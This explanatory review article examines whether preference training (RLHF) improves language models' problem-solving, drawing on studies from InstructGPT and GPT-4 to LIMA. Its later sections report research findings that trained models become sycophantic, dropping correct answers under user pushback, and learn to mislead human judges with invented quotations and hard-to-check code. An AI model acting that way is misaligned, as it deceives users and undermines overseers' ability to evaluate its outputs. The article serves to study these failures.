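Open-ended generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%, and the rest were mostly summarising, classifying and extracting information. There was no category for mathematics or programming. Ouyang and colleagues' illustrative prompts include two easy technical questions, how to take the derivative of the sine function and which language a piece of code is in, so customers may occasionally have sent such requests. Labellers were also told to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, which would tend to remove the hardest technical questions.

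This limits what InstructGPT can show about problem-solving. The reward model was trained on few comparisons, if any, between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard problem, and the policy got little training on such problems. If InstructGPT had made no progress in mathematics, either poor human judgement or the lack of mathematics in the data could have been the cause. Ouyang and colleagues also ran no benchmark of mathematics or programming problems, and the closest they ran was DROP. The 85% win rate therefore shows that people preferred InstructGPT for the things customers mostly wanted, but it is almost no evidence about hard problems.

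The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on tasks that are easy to score, then asked people which answers they preferred. They trained one version on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, two public collections that combine tasks such as classification and question answering with written instructions. People preferred the FLAN version to the model that had only supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 version in 26.8%. One reason Ouyang and colleagues give for these low rates is that classification and question answering were only a small part of what customers used the models for.

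InstructGPT responded to some requests that were rare in its training. Asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, it said that the list stored binomial coefficients, which was nearly right. GPT-3 responded to the same question with four multiple-choice options, though the researchers add that it answered the question about half the time. In this case, the training seems to have made the model attempt the task more reliably, which fits OpenAI's description of unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

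### Larger models gained where smaller ones lost

A few months after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that the alignment tax disappeared in large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers talked with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

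The policies started from models trained to behave as if every conversation followed a long prompt about a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The training included no supervised stage with human-written answers.

Bai and colleagues supervised the judging less closely than OpenAI had. They chose workers mainly for the quality of their writing and let them decide what was helpful. The researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. They did not expect workers to check many facts, and found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

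The benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects), OpenBookQA and two sets called ARC (school science), HellaSwag, Lambada (guessing the last word of a passage) and TriviaQA. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy after the training. When the prompt contained no examples, the two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, beat their base models on every benchmark except TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues call this improvement an alignment bonus.

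With examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same on average as their base models. Examples show a base model what kind of answer the question needs, so most of the bonus from preference training probably came from understanding the request better. The training was only a partial substitute for examples. Bai and colleagues argue that a truly helpful model should do as well with a plain instruction as a base model does with examples, and say that theirs were very far from this. On TruthfulQA, the training closed a bit less than half of the gap.

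The bonus still matters to users, who usually type a question without examples. A model that answers more of those questions correctly is more useful, even if a specialist could have got the same answers from the base model.

Model size alone does not explain why Anthropic found an alignment bonus and OpenAI an alignment tax, since the largest InstructGPT was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest model. The choice of tests also differed, and Anthropic's benchmarks did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT lost most. Both companies used HellaSwag, and their results on it conflict. Without examples in the prompt, plain preference training left OpenAI's largest model four points below GPT-3, while Anthropic's largest model improved. The two procedures differed in too many ways to say why. Bai and colleagues also note that nearly all their comparisons were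 of replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the large models better than the small ones.

### A gain in coding without comparisons of code

Bai and colleagues also ran the training on models that had already received supervised fine-tuning on Python code. The crowd workers were not told to test coding and probably had little expertise in it, so the comparisons contained hardly any code. Again, the small models got worse and the large ones improved on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of programming problems.

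Less varied answers could still have lowered pass@100, so Bai and colleagues tested the 52-billion-parameter model before and after the training with ten combinations of sampling settings, and used the best combination for each number of attempts. The trained model did better at every number of attempts from 1 to 100, so in this case the loss of variety did not cancel the gain.

But the improvement was modest, and a prompt alone did slightly better. The researchers gave the code model without preference training a description of a helpful assistant and some sample conversations, including a couple of coding examples. The prompt ended with the assistant saying that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. With this prompt before each problem, the code model solved more problems than the preference-trained model for many of the attempt counts tested. Preference training also didn't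 help when the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model write worse code.

The coding gain cannot have come from people recognising better programs, because they saw hardly any code. Bai and colleagues think the training probably made the model better at following instructions in general, and the result with the prompt supports this explanation.

### New skills or existing ones

Bai and colleagues ask whether the training teaches new skills or only focuses the model on some of what it already does. They do not claim to settle this, but they found a relevant pattern: for much of the training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

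Small adjustments to a model would produce this pattern. If training moves the policy a small distance d from its starting model, the reward changes roughly in proportion to d. The KL divergence starts at zero and cannot go below it, so it grows in proportion to d². The reward therefore grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues conjecture that behaviours within this range might count as ones the starting model already had.

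They also tried picking replies instead of training the policy. The starting model wrote up to 64 replies to each message, and the crowd worker saw only the reply with the highest reward model score. Very roughly, the best preference-trained models did as well or better, although the two results came from different stages of the project. Picking from 64 replies cannot give a model an ability it lacks, but it produced much of the same gain in preference.

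### Later OpenAI models and the claim

OpenAI later released stronger base models, along with versions given supervised or preference training. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested many of these models on the same benchmarks with the same settings. On most benchmarks, the versions with this extra training scored about the same as the base model or slightly lower, but they did better at coding.

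Scores also rose on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. With one example in the prompt, the base model code-davinci-002 scored 29.2, the supervised version text-davinci-002 scored 28.2, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 38.1. These were commercial releases, not a controlled experiment, so other changes between versions may have contributed.

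The gains in these studies disprove only the stronger claim that preference training never improves problem-solving. Douglas's weaker claim still holds, because the same studies include several cases without improvement. The smaller Anthropic models got worse, the larger ones gained nothing on average when the prompt contained examples, and InstructGPT needed extra training on ordinary text to recover most of what it had lost.

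These studies provide little evidence for or against his explanation, poor human judgement, because the people in them rarely had to choose between two solutions to a hard problem. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues compared a model's results on a full set of difficult exams before and after the training, which OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023.

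## 2023: GPT-4's exam results before and after human feedback

OpenAI tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, on exams written for people, from school biology to the American bar exam. An appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model's scores on the multiple-choice parts with the model's scores after training on human feedback. This comparison is the most direct published test of whether such training changes how many problems a large model can solve.

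Both models took the same 28 exam papers. Each prompt looked like an answer key, with sample questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct letter, followed by the new question. The model wrote an explanation and then chose a letter. A base model can do this well because it only has to continue the document.

The examples matter because preference training had produced no average gain in Anthropic's large models when the prompt contained examples. Giving examples to both versions of GPT-4 removed most of the trained model's advantage in understanding requests, so any remaining difference in scores would be better evidence of a difference in ability.

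### Almost no change on average

GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the exams before human feedback and 74.0% after it. Its score rose on 13 exam papers and fell on 15. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from its original training on text and that human feedback had not significantly affected it.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average score. In the table below, AP exams are American school exams that can earn university credit, the GRE is a test for admission to graduate school, and the AMC exams are school mathematics competitions. The number of correct answers is in brackets.

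| Paper | Questions | Base model | After human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% (35) | 71.7% (43) |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% (27) | 76.7% (23) |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% (30) | 57.8% (26) |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% (23) | 67.5% (27) |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0% (7) | 24.0% (6) |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0% (5) | 32.0% (8) |

On the AMC 12, the score rose from 20% to 32%, or from five correct answers to eight. Each question has five options, so guessing throughout would give five correct answers on average, and eight or more about one time in nine. The AMC 10 score is just as unreliable. The trained model got six questions right without the diagrams and five when it was also given the diagrams.

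Missing images may explain some of the fall in microeconomics. The trained model's scores in the table come from text-only runs, in which a filename replaced each graph. With the graphs, the model scored 90% on the microeconomics exam. In text-only runs of the AP Statistics exam, a common failure was to reply that the answer could not be determined without the graph. That reply is sensible when talking to a user, but on an exam a guess would sometimes be right.

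The best sign of a real gain is in chemistry. The model trained on human feedback did better on both chemistry exams, one of them from the US chemistry olympiad, and its combined score rose from 66 to 81 out of 120. But with 28 exams, two in the same subject could easily rise together by chance, and the two economics exams both fell, from a combined 52 to 46 out of 60. The score on the largest exam, a 1,080-question self-assessment for doctors, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Scores on three sommelier theory exams, with 979 questions in total, each rose by about two to three percentage points.

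Six of the exams test mathematics: SAT Math, AP Statistics and the last four in the table. The average of their six scores rose from 53.9% to 55.0%, but the total number of correct answers stayed at 142 out of 233.

A rough calculation from the number of questions in each exam suggests that chance alone could shift the difference between the two models' overall averages by two or three points either way. A small effect is therefore possible, but an average gain of ten points would have shown up. Some exams left little room for improvement, since the base model already scored 98% in biology and psychology. Both models scored close to the level of guessing on the AMC exams, where there was plenty of room to improve.

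GPT-4's scores on standard benchmarks also came from the base model. Before any human feedback, it solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems and 92% of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. OpenAI had trained the base model on part of GSM8K's training set, so the second score is partly due to training on similar problems.

### Truthfulness, confidence and preference

GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular but false answers. After training on human feedback, it was far better. For example, it rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. It still made mistakes on subtler questions. Asked for the surname of an American guitarist named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether the data for this training contained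 any of the test's questions.

This gain is compatible with the flat exam average. A base model's training data includes both the myth and the correction, and the model tends to continue a question with whatever people usually write next. Training on human feedback can make it more likely to give the correction without teaching it a new fact.

GPT-4 was less well calibrated after training with human feedback. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU by grouping answer options A to D according to the probability the model gave them, then checking how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy closely, but the match was much less close after training with human feedback.

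Preference training could have this effect without changing any answers. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and A is correct in 60% of such cases. If training rewards A by one point more than B, with β at 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies A's odds by 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. The model still picks A and is still right 60% of the time, but it is now overconfident. The published results do not show whether this happened to GPT-4.

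Labellers preferred the finished GPT-4's replies to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. For each prompt, OpenAI showed the labellers one reply from each model, in random order and without naming the models, and they judged whether each reply was what the user would have wanted.

Both of those models had already received human feedback, and GPT-4 also started from a much stronger base model, so the 70.2% doesn't measure what the feedback added. The report gives no win rate for GPT-4 against its own base model, so its evidence for the flat exam scores is much stronger than its evidence for the expected gain in preference.

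### Limits of the exam comparison

OpenAI compared the models only on multiple-choice questions because its way of collecting free-response answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That is a fair reason, but training on human feedback might have helped or hurt more on long written solutions, where a model has to organise an argument without options to choose from.

Besides pairwise preferences, OpenAI's training used supervised examples, data from experts who had tried to provoke dangerous answers, and rewards from GPT-4 itself, which classified replies against written rules. One rule distinguished refusals in the desired style from evasive or rambling ones. The exam results measure the combined effect of these methods. An average change of 0.3 points could be the net result of opposing effects, such as a gain from better explanations and a loss from too much caution.

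The report doesn't describe the comparisons the labellers made. The result fits Douglas's claim, but as with InstructGPT, the cause could be a lack of mathematics and science in the data rather than poor human judgement.

### Two versions of GPT-3.5

Comparing two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, the supervised text-davinci-002 and the preference-trained text-davinci-003, comes closer to isolating the effect of the preference stage. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested both models and four related ones on 21 language-understanding datasets. The tasks included finding names in a text, judging whether a review is positive and answering questions about a paragraph.

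The two models did about equally well on most tasks, and text-davinci-003 did worse on some. Ye and colleagues concluded that human feedback mainly made the answers more human-like. They suggest, but did not test, that the feedback adds too little knowledge to deepen a model's understanding of a task.

The average does not show how widely the results varied with the prompt. On SQuAD 1.1, text-davinci-003 had an F1 score of about 67 without examples, compared with 79 for text-davinci-002. With three examples, it scored 90 and text-davinci-002 scored 83. Without examples, 43% of text-davinci-003's answers matched exactly, compared with 65% for text-davinci-002. With three examples, the figures were 78% and 77%. The gap without examples is probably largely due to text-davinci-003 answering in full sentences, an explanation Ye and colleagues give for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that followed.

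Preference training may also have made the model less sensitive to how prompts are worded. With one example in the prompt, text-davinci-002's SQuAD score varied by about 20 points either way between prompts, while text-davinci-003's varied by just over one. Users would notice this difference even if the two models had the same best score.

Results on other tasks show no consistent direction. With three examples, text-davinci-003 gained 18 points over text-davinci-002 on one dataset for finding names and lost four on another. The comparison is also uneven, because Ye and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on all the questions in each dataset, text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the base model on only 100. Human judgement also shaped text-davinci-002, since its training examples included model outputs that labellers had given full marks. None of the tasks was advanced mathematics or programming,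 although Zheng and colleagues' tests of the same models found gains in coding.

### A thousand examples

If human feedback changes a model's behavior but not its exam scores, perhaps it mostly changes how the model presents what it already knows. Two months after GPT-4's release, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a strong form of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

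If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They chose 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the others themselves in a consistent, helpful tone. They asked crowd workers to compare the resulting model, LIMA, with existing assistants on 300 prompts.

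The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers reviewed 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent.

These percentages include ties, so GPT-4's answer was strictly better 57% of the time. The competing assistants also started from different base models, so LIMA's win over text-davinci-003 may be partly due to LLaMA. A bigger limitation is that the study measured preferences. It shows that a model can learn an attractive way of answering from very few examples, which supports the part of the hypothesis about format. But people's opinions of answers about travel plans or parenting are weak evidence about where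 a model learned abilities such as calculus.

### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had Llama-2-chat, a model with supervised and preference training, write answers to 1,000 prompts. At each token in an answer, they gave its base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

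The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen the tokens for the breed's name and weight. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

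Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a good assistant and three example answers before every request to a base model. The example answers acknowledge the question, work through it in detail and end with a friendly summary. On a test of 1,000 instructions, with answers judged on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their trained versions, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, which had been trained with human feedback.

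The prompting result is stronger evidence than the token counts. Three examples in a prompt can hardly teach a model facts about dogs or renewable energy, so the base model must have learned them already. The token counts treat every token alike, but in a calculation one different digit or operator can decide whether the result is right, and 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens. The base model was also given the chat model's text up to each point, so it might have predicted the last line of a solution whose first step it would never have produced itself.

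### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Later studies tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers, and it did less well there. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models of several families and sizes on growing numbers of examples, including 7,500 maths problems from GSM8K and 2,700 questions that take several steps to answer. Performance followed a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

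Here P is performance on the task, D is the number of training examples and b is a constant. If b were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. The models kept improving with more examples, mainly because their reasoning improved, whereas a model that only needed to learn the right format should stop improving after a small number. Models trained on a thousand examples of the task also did far better than those trained on a thousand general examples like LIMA's. The models could also learn facts from after their original training and use them to answer questions.

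This is evidence against the claim that later training only teaches format. But the models learned from correct answers to the same kind of problems as the test, so the results aren't evidence that human preferences teach more than format. They suggest that the content of the training data matters more than whether training comes before or after the model becomes an assistant.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes transferring only the superficial part of a trained model's behaviour to its base model and measuring how much of the improvement this reproduced. The superficial changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language. They also raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on school maths from about 7% to 23%, but the fully trained model still scored higher on both maths and TruthfulQA.

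Even a large rise in a maths score can be partly superficial, for example when a model starts attempting questions it would previously have rambled about. The remaining gap suggests a deeper change, but that change may not have come from human preferences, because the trained models had also gone through other stages of training.

The dispute is partly about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. The critics assume that a model with the ability should reach its best score after very little training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes to avoid this assumption by measuring how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task with the model's help. The longer the program has to be, the more extra information somebody has to supply to bring out the ability.

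The researchers compared randomly initialised, pretrained and fully trained versions of two small models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. The pretrained versions could already perform well, but only with long programs. After further training, much shorter programs achieved the same performance. On this account, the ability was within reach, as LIMA's supporters say, but the critics are right that getting at it can take a lot of training.

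The measure gives a degree rather than a yes or no, which I think is more useful for a preference-trained model. For example, GPT-4's worked examples gave the base model some of the information it was missing, and it then scored about the same as the preference-trained version.

### Capability or usability

The same question had come up in an argument over whether research on human feedback was good for AI safety. Some people in the field feared the research had sped up the development of dangerous systems. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on games and robots, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He wrote that the method made AI systems more useful but did not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. He also thought it mattered little commercially at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

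One commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. They thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He added that ChatGPT was built for conversation and easy to try, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and called the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest.

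The two sides disagreed about whether imitation could have produced an equally usable product, but neither argued that people's comparisons had taught the model to solve harder problems. The commenter doubted that imitation would have been enough, because writing enough good examples takes a lot of work and a reward gives finer control over what a model must not say. Another participant suggested that the two methods differ little in how well they produce good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones.

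The commenter then cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for hostile replies in February 2023, as an example of a product that had failed without human feedback. But that relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. In another reply, someone blamed poor training data, since earlier models without reinforcement learning had not shown the same repetitive behaviour.

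The experiments support each side on a different point. LIMA's results favour Christiano, because 1,000 examples were enough to compete with text-davinci-003. But labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size, which counts against him. On preventing bad answers, Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Its training data included just 13 examples of that kind, so more might have helped.

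## 2022 to 2025: what human raters reward when they cannot check the answer

InstructGPT's benchmark scores and GPT-4's exam results did not show whether raters had judged answers to hard problems badly or had seen too few such problems. From 2023, several research groups tested how well raters judge answers.

A reward model can learn about correctness from a comparison only if the rater can tell which answer is correct. Suppose one of two answers to a maths problem is right, and raters pick it with probability p. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the reward model that best fits these picks scores the right answer log( p / (1 − p) ) points higher. The gap is 2.2 points at 90% and 0.4 at 60%. At 50% it is zero, however many comparisons the raters make. Below 50%, the reward model learns to favour wrong answers.

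Raters can see other features, such as length, at a glance. If they pick the longer of two otherwise similar answers 70% of the time, the extra length is worth 0.85 points. That is about twice what correctness is worth when raters pick the correct answer 60% of the time. A policy can also write a longer answer far more easily than it can solve a harder problem.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list the ways human evaluators fall short. They think better practice could deal with several of these:

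- Raters make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. Many earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards haste, and some hand the work to a chatbot.
- Raters may not see everything that matters, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.
- Companies may choose unrepresentative raters, and some raters have harmful biases or could sabotage the data on purpose.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2023) calls some limits fundamental, meaning that no form of the method would fully remove them. People judge difficult tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time. They can also be misled, so a model can win approval it does not deserve. Collecting more careful judgements on a fixed budget also means collecting fewer of them.

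### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from a technical forum, with the one that got more upvotes marked as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each conversation and was instructed to make one of them worse.

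The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. This shows how much the reward rose among answers of similar length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Here L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward is highest when the answer is exactly that long. The win rates below are against the supervised model that training started from.

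| Comparisons | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset with judgements from hired raters, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, 15% of the gain was not due to length.

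The length formula did about as well as the reward model on all three sets, although it doesn't measure whether an answer is right. But some of the extra length may have been useful. When Singhal and colleagues had the supervised model write eight answers and kept the longest, the win rate on WebGPT was only 48%, even though these answers were longer than those of the model trained on the formula. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model trained on the formula had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

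These win rates come from language models standing in for human judges, and the models may have a length bias of their own. The reward models give evidence that doesn't depend on those judges. In testing, the WebGPT reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices. After the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, it predicted 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned very little from the raters apart from length. The same balancing lowered the Stack reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, so that model had learned something about content too. One possible reason is that forum users can try out a technical answer before they vote.

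Shorter answers can also win nearly as much approval. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training on WebGPT, the answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons against answers from standard training, which averaged 230 tokens.

### Confident wording

Raters can also score a wrong answer higher because it sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first looked at which faults lower an answer's overall rating. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts from one to five by their own criteria, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had a much smaller effect.

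In their main experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Workers rated 1,500 outputs and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of these outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

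| Style of output | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the confident outputs, which actually contained the most. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to score the confident style higher, even though it had about twice as many errors.

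Haste probably explains part of this. Workers received £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs and typically earned more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. The researchers may also have missed some errors by using the most common mark for each output, since a mistake that only one worker noticed would not count. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased. None of this easily explains why the crowd's error count fell as the true count rose.

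Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of confidence and ratings of overall quality. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with human feedback, sounded more confident than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This suggests that the training adds confidence faster than quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

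### Agreement with the user

People may also reward answers that agree with them, and a model that learns this will give up correct answers under pressure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define sycophancy as seeking approval in ways a model's developers don't want. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on questions that included school competition maths and university exams. After each answer, they replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, an assistant's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

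For a user, this is a loss of problem-solving performance that ordinary benchmarks miss, because a benchmark doesn't argue back.

To see whether human comparisons encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using these features predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, although GPT-4 judged truthfulness and may sometimes have been misled. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

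The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The easiest misconceptions included the claim that climate change is a hoax. One of the hardest was that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, which is false because the square root of two times itself is two. A model wrote 4,096 replies agreeing with the user, and a reward model selected the most convincing. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a brief, unexplained correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

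Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained correction in most cases, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so they had no reason to feel flattered by the reply that agreed with the misconception, although some of them may have shared it. Both replies were persuasive, and the workers could not always tell which was true.

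In a related test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies about each misconception, and a judge picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the replies picked by a perfect judge were sycophantic, compared with about 75% of those picked by the Claude 2 reward model. In many cases, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply even though the model had also written a truthful one.

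Still, preference training does not always increase sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to flatter a user's arguments and to repeat a user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies were less likely to repeat a user's mistakes or adopt a user's wrong answer. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

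Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes supervised fine-tuning, so these findings don't show that comparisons alone are responsible.

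Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy research does not measure whether people perceive the models' replies as sycophantic. This objection matters less for problem-solving than for claims about flattery, because switching from a right answer to a wrong one makes the reply worse whatever the user thinks of its tone.

### Approval without accuracy

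Each of these experiments shows a bias in judgement, but none measures how training on such judgements affects both approval and accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures both effects on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading test whose correct answers are based on the judgement of three to five people working without a time limit. The second task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

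The researchers started from small models, with 7 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on each task with supervised learning. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

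For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated human checking. A pilot study had shown that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

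Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
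|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. People approved more of the outputs because they accepted more of the wrong ones. In one case, they were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

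Carelessness alone does not explain the judges' additional errors. Readers used their full three minutes with both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors after the model's training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

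Judges' explanations of their verdicts show how the outputs changed. Before training, the question-answering model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by arguing for one option and then the other. After training, it argued consistently for one side and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about free access to research journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge accepted the answer because of the statistics.

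The trained model's programs had fewer of the obvious faults that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to follow, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so judges relied more on their own tests. On one problem, both the original and trained models wrote incorrect programs. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but the judge could easily find its fault. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the judge wrote.

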